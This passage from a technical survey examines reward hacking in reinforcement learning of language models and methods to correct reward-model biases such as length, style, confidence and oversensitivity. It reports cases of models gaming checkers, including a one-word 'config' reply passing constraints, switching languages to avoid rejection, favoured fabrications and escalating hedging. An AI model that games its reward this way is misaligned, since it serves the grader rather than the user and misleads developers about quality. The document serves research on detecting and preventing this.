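The initial error rate did not predict the damage well. One checker accepted near misses on either side of the right answer, and another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at first but did more harm, apparently because it trained the model to give answers that were consistently too high or too low. Using a perfect checker at every tenth step mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using one at every second step. Even then, the model usually kept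 the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Systematic false negatives were less dangerous, because a model can learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected everything in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. False passes caused by a real grader's blind spots don't always become more common during training. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with incomplete software tests in which the share of false passes did not increase over 800 training steps.

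### CALIF

Some false positives arise because the checker tests only part of what people want. In verifiable instruction following, a request comes with constraints that a program can check, and the reward is the share of constraints met. The reward doesn't depend on whether the response answers the request. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to explain a Python function without repeating any word more than five times. After training on this reward, the model's whole answer was "config", which passed.

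Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), adjusts the reward using the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before training. It measures how natural a response is as an answer to the request alone, using the average log-probability that the reference model gives each token when the constraints are left out of the prompt. Before training, the reference model writes one response to the full prompt and one to the request without constraints. Their average log-probabilities become the lower and upper limits. During training,

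- a rollout below the lower limit keeps the checker's reward,
- a rollout between the limits gets an extra 0.1 if it met any constraint,
- a rollout above the upper limit gets zero.

The upper limit guards against repetitive text, which is highly predictable. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded higher log-probability, responses from Qwen3-1.7B grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became very repetitive, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 10. The bonus is only 0.1, but it alone determines the advantages when every rollout in a group meets all its constraints, because GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards.

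Across five model configurations with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the uncorrected method raised the share of prompts with all constraints met from 27.0% to 44.9%, but average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. With CALIF, the share rose to 34.6% and quality was 4.59. On Qwen3-1.7B, a KL penalty strong enough to preserve quality raised the share only from 22.2% to 23.0%, while CALIF raised it to 28.8%.

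CALIF had a 78.1% win rate over the uncorrected method in direct comparisons of response quality, counting each tie as half a win. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, judged 1,500 pairs in both orders, giving CALIF 1,065 wins, 222 losses and 213 ties, which included verdicts that changed with the order. No people rated the responses, and the comparison measures the quality that the uncorrected method had sacrificed, not the constraints on which that method did better. CALIF uses no trusted labels. Its limits depend on the reference model already answering the request well, so it can help preserve that model's quality but does little to help exceed it.

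## Removing bias from length, style, confidence and source

Since a score-only correction treats equal scores alike, a developer who wants to separate a good short answer from a padded mediocre one has to measure length as well. The general method is to compare outputs of equal quality, estimate how much the score changes with the feature, and subtract that amount:

corrected score = score − bias(feature)

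Suppose experts label 100 answers, half of them long, and the grader adds 0.3 to the score of every long answer. The last three columns each show the scores after a different correction.

| Answers | Number | True reward | Raw score | Score-only correction | Subtract 0.42 if long | Subtract 0.30 if long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, adequate | 40 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Short, good | 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
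| Long, adequate | 20 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| Long, good | 30 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.6 |

The score-only correction replaces each score with the average label at that score, so good short answers and adequate long ones still tie, now at 0.4. The simplest length correction takes the difference between the average scores of long and short answers (0.78 − 0.36 = 0.42) and subtracts it from every long answer's score. But 0.12 of that difference reflects better quality, since the long answers were good more often, so the correction leaves every long answer 0.12 too low. Comparing only answers with the same true reward gives the correct length bias of 0.3. At a pressure of 20, subtracting 0.3 from long answers' scores multiplies the odds of a good short answer against an adequate long one by about 400.

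### Length

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) estimate the length bias without labels. They assume that longer answers are, on average, as good as shorter ones, so they treat the whole trend of score with length as bias. In the example above, their method would subtract 0.42.

The main version of the method uses *locally weighted regression*. For each output, it takes the scored outputs closest in length, gives the nearest ones the most weight, and fits a straight line of score against length. The line's value at the output's own length is the estimated bias. The method repeats the fit a few times, giving outliers less weight, and then subtracts the final estimate from the output's score. Because it fits each reward model's own scores, it adapts to their scale, whereas a fixed penalty per character can be too weak for one reward model and too strong for another.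 Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

On RewardBench, the correction raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by 2.9 points on average, and no model lost more than about one point. The average strength of the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. However, the shorter answer is correct in 60% of RewardBench's pairs, so a correction that favours short answers has an advantage. Consistent with this, the gain was largest when Huang and colleagues subtracted 1.4 times the estimated bias.

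The training results are more informative. Huang and colleagues had a reward model score five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones for DPO. The results below are for Llama-3-8B and one reward model. The win rate is based on GPT-4's judgements and statistically adjusted for length.

| Scores used for DPO | Win rate | Average length (characters) |
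|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 23.9% | 1,967 |
| Raw | 41.8% | 2,404 |
| Fixed length penalty | 50.0% | 1,989 |
| Local regression | 51.4% | 1,867 |

Local regression beat the raw scores by about 7 to 10 points in all four combinations of language model and reward model. The fixed penalty achieved between 42% and 85% of that gain, so in most combinations correcting for length at all mattered at least as much as the choice of method. The same regression works for other countable features. Applying it to the number of headers, lists and bold phrases improved RewardBench accuracy by 1.9 points.

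### Outputs of particular models

Some reward models overrate the outputs of particular language models. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, found that several gave Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained on preferences, higher average scores than much stronger models. Their correction uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, which summarise users' votes between pairs of anonymous models. The ratings imply a win rate:

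expected win rate = 1 / ( 1 + 10^((reference model's rating − overrated model's rating)/400) )

A model rated 100 points below the reference should win 36% of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues had both models answer 20,000 prompts and scored the answers. They then looked for a single offset to add to all the overrated model's scores so that its average Bradley–Terry win probability matched the expected win rate.

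The offset alone wouldn't help in reinforcement learning, where all the rollouts usually come from one model and so get the same offset, which cancels out. Zhu and colleagues therefore used the shifted scores to decide which answer in each pair was better, and fine-tuned the reward model on these new preferences. They hope this teaches it to stop rewarding whatever led it to overrate some answers.

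Zhu and colleagues tested five reward models on RM-Bench, where accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 points. The most biased one improved from 69.9% to 71.5% overall, and from 68.7% to 73.9% on chat. Training it on the same answers without the offset gave 70.0% overall, so the offset accounts for nearly all of its gain. The least biased reward model got slightly worse. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, accuracy fell for three of the five, so the method may not generally reduce the influence of style. They did not train a language model on the corrected scores.

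The correction also carries over the voters' preferences. Huang and colleagues compared their rankings with a version of the Arena ranking that adjusts for length. That adjustment would be unnecessary if voters ignored length, so calibrating to unadjusted ratings could make the grader favor long answers again. Because an Arena rating averages over many kinds of request, it also can't show whether a model deserves its high scores on a particular kind.

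### Format

A reward model trained on comparisons can develop a format bias because comparisons don't determine the constant it adds to all the scores for a prompt. *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the network can attach this constant to the format of the answers instead of to the prompt. If every training answer to a request for a technical article is a technical article, a bonus for that format cancels out when those answers are compared, so training doesn't correct it. During reinforcement learning, the language model may then write a technical article when the user wanted something else.

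In one example, a prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scored a technical article (−3.01) above an advertisement (−3.15). After correction with *Prompt Bias Calibration*, the advertisement (−4.19) scored above the article (−5.76).

The method adds a second output to the reward model, which reads only the prompt and predicts the average score of answers to it. An extra term in the training loss penalises the squared difference between each answer's score and this prediction. During reinforcement learning, the developer subtracts the prediction from the score. The subtraction is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cannot change how strongly the scores favour one format over another. Any change in which format wins must come from the extra loss term. The subtraction may, however, make PPO more stable.

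With Llama-2-7B, training on the corrected scores raised accuracy on DROP, a reading test, from 29.5% to 31.6%, but lowered it on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 31.7% to 31.0%. The correction also lowered the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's chat pairs from 89.7% to 74.0%. Correcting for length as well avoided most of that loss and raised the trained model's conversation score from 3.09 to 3.67 out of 10, whereas correcting for format alone lowered it to 2.98. These benchmarks measure knowledge and general quality, so they provide little evidence of whether the model kept to the format users requested.

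### Stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour confident statements. They made two copies of each answer they took from RewardBench, adding a stated confidence of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, for both the better and the worse answers, even though the copies were otherwise identical.

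Confidence needs a different correction from length, because high confidence should raise the score of a correct answer and lower the score of a wrong one. Leng and colleagues propose two ways to achieve this.

*PPO-M* fine-tunes the reward model on the four versions of each preference pair before training. The reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher when its stated confidence is high, and the rejected answer higher when its stated confidence is low.

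*PPO-C* leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence statement, scores the remaining answer, and compares this score with a running average of earlier ones:

corrected score = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here confidence runs from 0 to 1. If the running average is 1.0, an answer that scores 1.5 is adjusted to 1.9 when its confidence is 0.9 and to 1.1 when its confidence is 0.1. An answer that scores 0.5 is adjusted to 0.1 when its confidence is 0.9 and to 0.9 when its confidence is 0.1.

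The table shows results for Llama-3-8B when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. ECE measures the gap between the stated confidence and the share of correct answers. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA ECE | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.17 | 11.0% | 0.88 |
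| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.12 | 11.9% | 0.84 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.05 | 10.5% | 0.80 |

Both methods reduced overconfidence without much effect on accuracy, but the model learned little about when to be confident. On CommonsenseQA, the chance that a correct answer got higher confidence than a wrong one was 58% with ordinary PPO, 56% with PPO-M and 58% with PPO-C. Assigning confidence at random would give 50%. The lower ECE probably came mostly from lower confidence overall. On GSM8K, the PPO-C model's stated confidence still averaged around 90%, although about nine in ten of its answers were wrong.

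Neither method uses new labels, so both rely on existing judgements of quality. In the running example, the fabrication's score of 1.0 is far above the base policy's average of 0.52. If the model also claimed 90% confidence, PPO-C would raise the fabrication's score to 1.38, and training would reinforce it more strongly.

### When the feature is a sign of quality

Subtracting a feature's whole effect removes useful information if the feature partly reflects quality. For example, a longer answer may contain a step that the user needs. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a baseline that adjusted only for length raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 42.0% to 72.0%, but lowered it from 87.6% to 46.3% on the easy pairs, where the right answer has the more elaborate style. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer and harder test set, fell from 74.0% to 64.6%. These results come from a single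 run.

Huang and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the estimated bias by a constant before subtracting it. A constant of zero leaves the score unchanged, and a constant of one removes all of the estimated bias. Trusted labels can help choose the constant, and the two-stage isotonic regression described earlier uses them to keep the part of length that predicts quality. The right amount of correction also varies between requests, since a one-line summary and a full proof call for different lengths. *CoLD* (2025) describes an existing method that separates a length reward from a quality reward and recombines them according to the request.

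A low correlation between score and length is a poor target in itself. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 on RM-Bench for a standard reward model and 0.47 for the best debiasing method tested. We can't tell how much of the remaining 0.47 is bias without knowing how strongly length and quality are related in those answers.

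Correcting for a simple feature doesn't fix every error. If the thorough answer in the running example cites as many sources as the fabrication, a correction for the number of citations lowers both scores equally, and the fabrication keeps its lead of 0.2. The two answers differ in whether their sources exist, so a person or a program has to check them.

### Tests with matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two outputs that differ only in the suspect feature, like the confidence copies above. It holds quality fixed by construction, so it can both estimate a bias and test a correction. A developer can run the test in four steps:

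1. Take outputs that the current model produces and edit each one to add or remove the feature.
2. Have people check a sample of the edits, because a rewrite can introduce errors or leave out content.
3. Score both versions and average the change in score.
4. Do the same with harmless edits, such as paraphrases that leave the feature alone, and compare the results.

The comparison with harmless edits matters because graders can react to any rewording. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues this for tests of language models in general and recommends paraphrases as a baseline. If padding an answer raises its score by 0.30 on average and paraphrasing raises it by 0.05, padding itself accounts for about 0.25.

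Editing in both directions gives stronger evidence. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds the suspected feature to the lower-scoring answer of a pair and removes it from the higher-scoring one, then checks whether the scores move as expected. *DynaCF* (2026) also counts how often a preferred answer loses to the rejected one once its style is neutralised. That count is especially relevant to best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. When exact pairs are impossible, a developer can regress the grader's preference on the difference in length and use the preference predicted at equal length, as *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) does. The regression controls only for the features it includes.

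Matched pairs can also reveal corrections that went too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models could pick the right answer to a mathematics problem over a wrong one when the right answer was either concise or wordy. An older model picked the right answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, picked the right answer less often when it was wordy. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the right answer also reduced accuracy, by 22.6% on average.

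Fein and colleagues averaged the difference in the reward model's internal activations between the two versions in each pair, then removed the part of every activation that lay along this average direction. This reduced the length and hedging biases without a significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. It didn't work well for sycophancy or for the styles of particular models, so the bias that CHARM addresses may be harder to isolate than length.

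### Biases that move during training

Removing one bias from a reward can lead a model to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters using GRPO, subtracting a penalty for each token from the reward. The model's answers became shorter, but it also stated higher confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with free-form answers. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. One possible reason is that dropping qualifications is an easy way to shorten an answer.

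Tests on a fixed set of outputs can't rule out that a correction will shift the bias to another feature during training. Subtracting the linear effect of length reduces its measured effect to zero on the data used to estimate it, and leaves the measured effects of other features unchanged. But training then produces different outputs, on which those effects may be different. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, one that shifts the bias elsewhere, and one that lowers the true reward can all give identical results on the original outputs, even if the true reward of each output is known. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none reported with the evidence needed to tell these cases apart.

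They recommend testing a correction on the outputs of at least two models after best-of-N selection or training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. This can catch a shift toward a feature only if someone measures that feature, so a developer should also have experts read some of the highest-scoring outputs without telling them which bias the correction was meant to remove.

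## Putting scores on a common scale across prompts

A training run covers thousands of prompts but usually has a single β. The tilt depends on score differences divided by β, so it moves the model further on prompts where the scores are more spread out, even if the true rewards differ by the same amount. Suppose we add a second prompt to the running example, with the same three kinds of answer, base probabilities and true rewards, but with grader scores four times as large (1.6, 3.2 and 4.0). A pressure of 5 then has the same effect on the second prompt as a pressure of 20 has on the first. At a pressure of 5, the model fabricates 2.0% of its answers to the first prompt and 35.5% to the second.

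No single β suits both prompts. A pressure of about 9 suits the first, but it makes the model fabricate 93% of its answers to the second. The best pressure for the second is about 2.25, which gives the first a mean true reward of 0.60 instead of 0.734.

### How rescaling changes the gaps

The usual remedies replace the score with one of the following:

centred score = score − reference

standardised score = (score − mean) / SD

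log-sigmoid score = −log( 1 + exp( −(score − reference) ) )

rank = position among the base policy's outputs, from 0 to 1, as defined earlier

The mean and standard deviation (SD) come from the scores for one prompt, and the reference is a score the developer picks for that prompt. The table gives the resulting gaps in the example, where the mean and SD come from the scores of the base policy's outputs and the reference is the thorough answer's score.

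| Score used | Prompt 1: thorough minus plain | Prompt 1: fabricated minus thorough | Prompt 2: thorough minus plain | Prompt 2: fabricated minus thorough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Centred | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Standardised | 2.17 | 1.08 | 2.17 | 1.08 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.22 | 0.10 | 1.09 | 0.32 |
| Rank | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Centring doesn't change the gaps between a prompt's scores, so it can't change the tilt, although it can make policy-gradient updates less noisy. Only standardising and ranking put the two prompts' scores on a common scale.

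Standardising scores within each prompt can also remove real differences between prompts. Answers to a question about a drug dose might differ by 0.8 in true reward, while answers to a greeting differ by 0.02. Scores with good rating calibration would reflect that difference, and standardising would erase it. Standardising therefore makes sense when the spread of the scores is a poor guide to how much the answers differ in quality. A developer with labels on several outputs per prompt can check this by comparing the spread of the labels with the spread of the scores.

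Standardising also enlarges noise, the weakness already noted in GRPO. Random error with an SD of 0.01 grows to 0.05 on a prompt where real differences in quality give the scores an SD of 0.2, and to 1 on a prompt where all the answers are equally good. Dividing by SD + 0.1 instead would keep the error at 0.03 and 0.09, but would make the scales less equal across prompts.

### Flattening high scores

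The log-sigmoid transformation comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues' *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). They call an output good if people would prefer it to a reference answer, and they want training to multiply each output's base probability by P(good)^(1/β). The tilt does this if the score is log P(good). Under the Bradley–Terry model, P(good) is the sigmoid of the gap between the output's score and the reference's, which gives the formula above.

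The transformation has the largest effect on answers that score far above the reference. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. A reader might hardly notice the difference, but at β = 1 the tilt on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second against the first by about 10. With the transformed scores, the factor is 1.01. An answer can gain at most log 2, or 0.69, over the reference, however high its raw score. Well below the reference, the transformation is almost linear, so differences in scale between prompts remain there, as the table shows.

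A plain sigmoid, without the logarithm, also compresses differences between low scores. Answers that beat the reference 1% and 0.1% of the time are 2.3 apart on the log-sigmoid scale but only 0.009 apart on the plain one. Training on a plain sigmoid would therefore do little to replace terrible answers with poor ones.

Wang and colleagues used PPO to train a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful. They set each prompt's reference at the 85th percentile of the base policy's scores, estimated from 64 sampled answers per prompt. At every KL divergence they tried, the transformed scores gave better results than the raw ones, according to two larger models. The trained model also formatted fewer of its answers as lists, which the reward model overvalued.

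Neither half of the method worked alone. Centring changed nothing, as the theory predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero on every prompt did worse than using the raw scores. Comparison data don't determine the constant added to each prompt's scores, so zero might be higher than every answer's score on one prompt and lower than every answer's score on another.

The transformation also gives a way to combine graders. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given answer, the sum of the two log-sigmoid scores is the log-probability that the answer is good in both respects. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on each property, and another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw Bradley–Terry scores have the same sum, so the tilt weights them equally. With transformed scores and β = 1, the tilt gives the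 balanced answer 1.8 times as much weight as the other.

### Ranks and InfAlign

Balashankar and colleagues use ranks in a method they call calibrate-and-transform:

1. Before training, sample K responses to each prompt from the base policy and score them. They used K = 100.
2. During training, estimate each rollout's rank by comparing its score with those of the K responses.
3. Apply a function Φ to the rank. The choice of Φ depends on how people will use the finished model.
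4. Train on Φ(rank) with the usual KL penalty.

In the ten-prompt plot described earlier, the mismatch between scores and ranks varied across prompts, so a single β would have affected each prompt differently. The ranks weren't necessarily closer to the truth, since even a perfectly accurate score would depart from its ranks if response quality were unevenly spread.

If no two outputs tie, using ranks makes the amount of optimisation identical for every prompt. The tilt's KL divergence from the base policy and its win rate against that policy under the grader's ranking depend only on β and Φ. With the ranks themselves as scores and β = 0.1, the KL divergence is 1.30 nats and the win rate is 90% on every prompt. A developer can therefore compare choices of Φ without training anything.

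Using the rank unchanged as the reward maximises the ordinary win rate at a given penalty. If users will see the best of four samples, exp(10 × rank) is close to optimal. If an attacker will draw four samples and use the least safe, −exp(−10 × rank) is close to optimal, because most of the reward then comes from avoiding the worst outputs. In tests with PaLM 2 models, such functions raised best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarisation over the best existing method. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same kind of preference data, so it may share some errors with the grader used for training.

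The best-of-4 function needs a grader that is accurate on the highest-scoring answers. In the running example, raw scores make the fabricated answer's lead over the thorough one half as large as the thorough answer's lead over the plain one. The best-of-4 function makes it 3.5 times as large.

Estimating ranks introduces errors. With 100 responses, there is a 95% probability that all the estimates for a prompt are within 0.14 of the exact ranks. As the model improves, more rollouts outscore all 100 responses and tie at a rank of 1, so their ranks no longer distinguish them.

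Balashankar and colleagues also report that calibration makes reward models less dependent on spurious cues. They added a phrase such as "Sure" to the preferred answers in the training data. The calibrated reward model was then more accurate on test pairs where the phrase appeared in the rejected answer. But converting scores to ranks never reverses the order of two answers to the same prompt, so some other difference between the two reward models probably explains the result.

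### An exact normaliser

Ranks also simplify the tilt's normaliser, Z. For raw scores, Z is the average of exp(score/β) over the base policy's outputs, and a few rare, high-scoring outputs can dominate it. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that if the scores follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a reasonable estimate of Z would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when there are no ties, so the average becomes an integral with a simple solution:

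Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β · ( exp(1/β) − 1 )

At β = 0.1, this is 0.1 × (22,026.5 − 1), or about 2,203, for every prompt and every reward model. The probability of the highest-ranked output rises the most, by a factor of exp(10)/2,203, or about 10. When β is small, the largest factor is close to 1/β. Raw scores have no such limit, so the probability of an output that scores far above the rest can rise by a much larger factor.

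The formula fails when many outputs tie. The running example has only three possible answers, and at β = 0.1 its Z is 1,526, which makes the fabrication 14 times as common instead of the 10 times the formula gives. The fabrication then reaches 4.3% of answers on both prompts, whereas raw scores would give 6.7% on the first and 96.8% on the second. For scores with few possible values, Matrenok and colleagues compute the average directly.

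Knowing Z makes it possible to train on one output at a time. DPO needs pairs because Z cancels out of the difference between two outputs. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) instead minimises, over single scored outputs,

( rank − β · log Z − β · log( model(y) / base(y) ) )²

The loss is zero for every output if and only if the model equals the tilt on the ranks. The outputs can come from any source, including a fixed dataset.

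QRPO worked even with crude rank estimates. For the final models on one of the two main chat datasets, it compared each training output with only one base-policy answer to the same prompt, so every estimated rank was 0 or 1. More comparison answers helped when the training outputs came from the base policy, but made little difference when they came from a stronger model, since most of those outputs would rank near the top anyway.

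On a chat benchmark that adjusts for length, QRPO's win rates with a Llama model were 50.6% and 49.8% on the two datasets, compared with 49.2% and 47.0% for the best of three competing methods. With a Mistral model, it led by 0.4 points on one dataset and tied on the other. On programming problems, its average pass rate was 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 20.9% before training. These results show that ranks are workable, but they don't show that ranks caused the gains, because the methods also differ in other ways.

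### Equally good answers with different scores

Ranks discard the size of differences, so they share the weakness of standardised scores on prompts where all the answers are equally good. The ranks still run from 0 to 1, and at β = 0.1 the model still moves 1.30 nats, based only on differences that don't matter. The harm depends on whether those differences are random or follow a pattern.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found large and possibly learnable differences between the scores of equally good answers. In one test, the prompt asked for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, and a leading reward model, Skywork V1, scored several names. The two winners of the women's doubles got −8.2 and −1.7. Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, got −19.3, lower than the −18.8 for Jack Sock, who won nothing that year.

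They call this *oversensitivity* and measure it separately from the ability to tell good answers from bad:

discriminative ability = P( score(a) > score(b) + ε, given that a is better than b )

specificity = P( |score(a) − score(b)| ≤ ε, given that a and b are equally good )

Here ε is the largest score gap that counts as a tie. A grader can order every unequal pair correctly and still have low specificity. Suppose quality comes in whole levels, and the grader adds an error spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 levels. It never misorders answers from different levels. But if ε is a tenth of a level, the specificity is 0.1 × (2 − 0.1), or 19%, so 81% of equally good pairs get scores more than ε apart. Most reward-model benchmarks would miss this because they are built on the assumption that one answer is always better.

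### Grouping scores into levels

Viswanathan and colleagues propose replacing the scores with a few discrete levels. They first estimate how uncertain each score is by running the reward model four times, each time with a random 2% of its internal units switched off. For two answers with scores r₁ and r₂ and estimated standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the probability that the underlying scores lie within Δ of each other is

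N( (Δ − (r₁ − r₂)) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) ) − N( (−Δ − (r₁ − r₂)) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) )

where N is the cumulative normal distribution. The method groups answers so that this probability exceeds a threshold for every pair in a group, then numbers the groups in order of their average scores. Training uses these whole numbers as the rewards.

For a reward model called GRM, Δ was 5 and the threshold was 0.6. If two scores are 3 apart and each has a standard deviation of 2, the probability that they differ by less than Δ is 0.76, so the answers can share a level. If the scores are 6 apart, the probability is 0.36, which is too low for the answers to share a level. The settings for each reward model came from only 13 handwritten prompts with labelled groups of equally good answers. Grouping made GRPO training about 15% slower.

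The table shows the effect on a part of RewardBench 2 in which prompts can have several right answers. The test treats all right answers as equally good and all wrong answers as equally bad. It counts two scores as tied if they differ by at most 10% of the spread of scores for that prompt.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, levels | Specificity, raw | Specificity, levels |
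|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

Specificity rose for all four, but some right and wrong answers ended up on the same level. The benchmark's own accuracy measure requires every right answer to outscore every wrong one. On that measure, Skywork V1 fell from 99.0% to 74.5% and GRM from 83.3% to 35.3%.

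To test whether training exploits oversensitivity, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known flaw. In most of the training comparisons, the preferred answer was the one that followed instructions correctly. In the other 10% or 20%, both answers were equally correct and the preferred one had more hedging words, such as "possibly". With 20%, a language model trained on the raw scores improved at the task at first, then got worse as it hedged more and more. Its answer to one riddle began as "a Casino possibly a nightclub" and became nearly unreadable. A model trained on discrete levels instead hedged a little and stayed accurate. Training on the raw scores reduced accuracy somewhat even with 10%.

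GRPO's standardisation probably contributed to the model's hedging, since a rollout that scores slightly higher for hedging can get the same advantage as the only correct answer in another group. When all the answers in a group have the same score level, their advantages are zero, and training on that prompt no longer pushes the model towards hedging.

A more realistic experiment used the four reward models in the table to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of chat, mathematics and instruction-following prompts. Testing each reward model with two KL penalties on three benchmarks gave 24 comparisons between raw scores and levels. Levels were better by more than one standard deviation in 10 and about equal in 14. The benchmarks have checkable answers, so these gains don't depend on judgments by another model. But each comparison rests on three runs per method, and at least one failure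 isn't visible in the count. In one run with levels from Skywork V2, the model learned to answer the examples in the prompt instead of the actual mathematics question, which widened the spread between runs enough for the comparison to count as equal.

Levels can also make an overrated answer more attractive. If the method put the thorough and fabricated answers in one group, the model would fabricate at most 1% of the time. If it kept them apart, the plain, thorough and fabricated answers would get rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The fabricated answer would then lead the thorough one by as much as the thorough one leads the plain one, up from half as much. With β adjusted so that the thorough answer gains on the plain one as much as it did at a pressure of 9, the model would fabricate 26% of the time instead of 5%.

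## Deciding how hard to optimise

Corrected scores still contain errors, so a developer has to decide how far training may move the model. In the running example, the best optimisation pressure on the uncorrected scores is about 9. A developer can't find a real model's optimum from a three-line table, but researchers have measured how quality generally changes with pressure and, more recently, how the number of labels affects that relationship.

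### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from the labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model against each of these and tracked the gold reward. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, they found

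gold reward gain with best-of-N = d · (a − b·d)

gold reward gain with reinforcement learning = d · (a − b·log d)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 before testing it up to N = 60,000.

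Larger reward models had a smaller b, so over-optimisation set in later. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A language model five times larger started with a higher gold reward, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, because a model can change in many ways that don't affect its reward. A KL limit that works for one method is therefore a poor guide to the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's win rates in place of the gold reward and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO.

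### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. It has a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p, so p measures how much the answers to different prompts overlap. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompts to come. The trained model may move at most K nats from the base policy on average, and the base policy picks its answers without regard to reward. Then, however the developer uses the labels,

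gain in mean true reward ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. The bound involving K follows from the identity for J, which implies that no model's J can exceed β · log Z. Take the true reward, measured from its mean, as the score. For normally distributed rewards, log Z is σ²/(2β²), so

gain ≤ β·K + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every β. The right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2K), where it equals σ√(2K).

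The other bound comes from counting the labelled responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of those are possible answers to a new prompt. The labels carry no information about other responses, so choosing among those gains nothing on average. A model can do no better than to give the best labelled response, and the expected maximum of k independent normal draws is at most σ√(2·log k) above their mean. The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of ignoring the labels.

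The table shows the bound for p = 0.01.

| Comparisons (M) | log(1 + 2pM), in nats | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.3σ |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.5σ |

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget K should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves possible gains unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Since nobody knows p for a real dataset, the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one. If a budget worked well with 10,000 comparisons, having 100,000 would justify adding at most log 10, or 2.3 nats.

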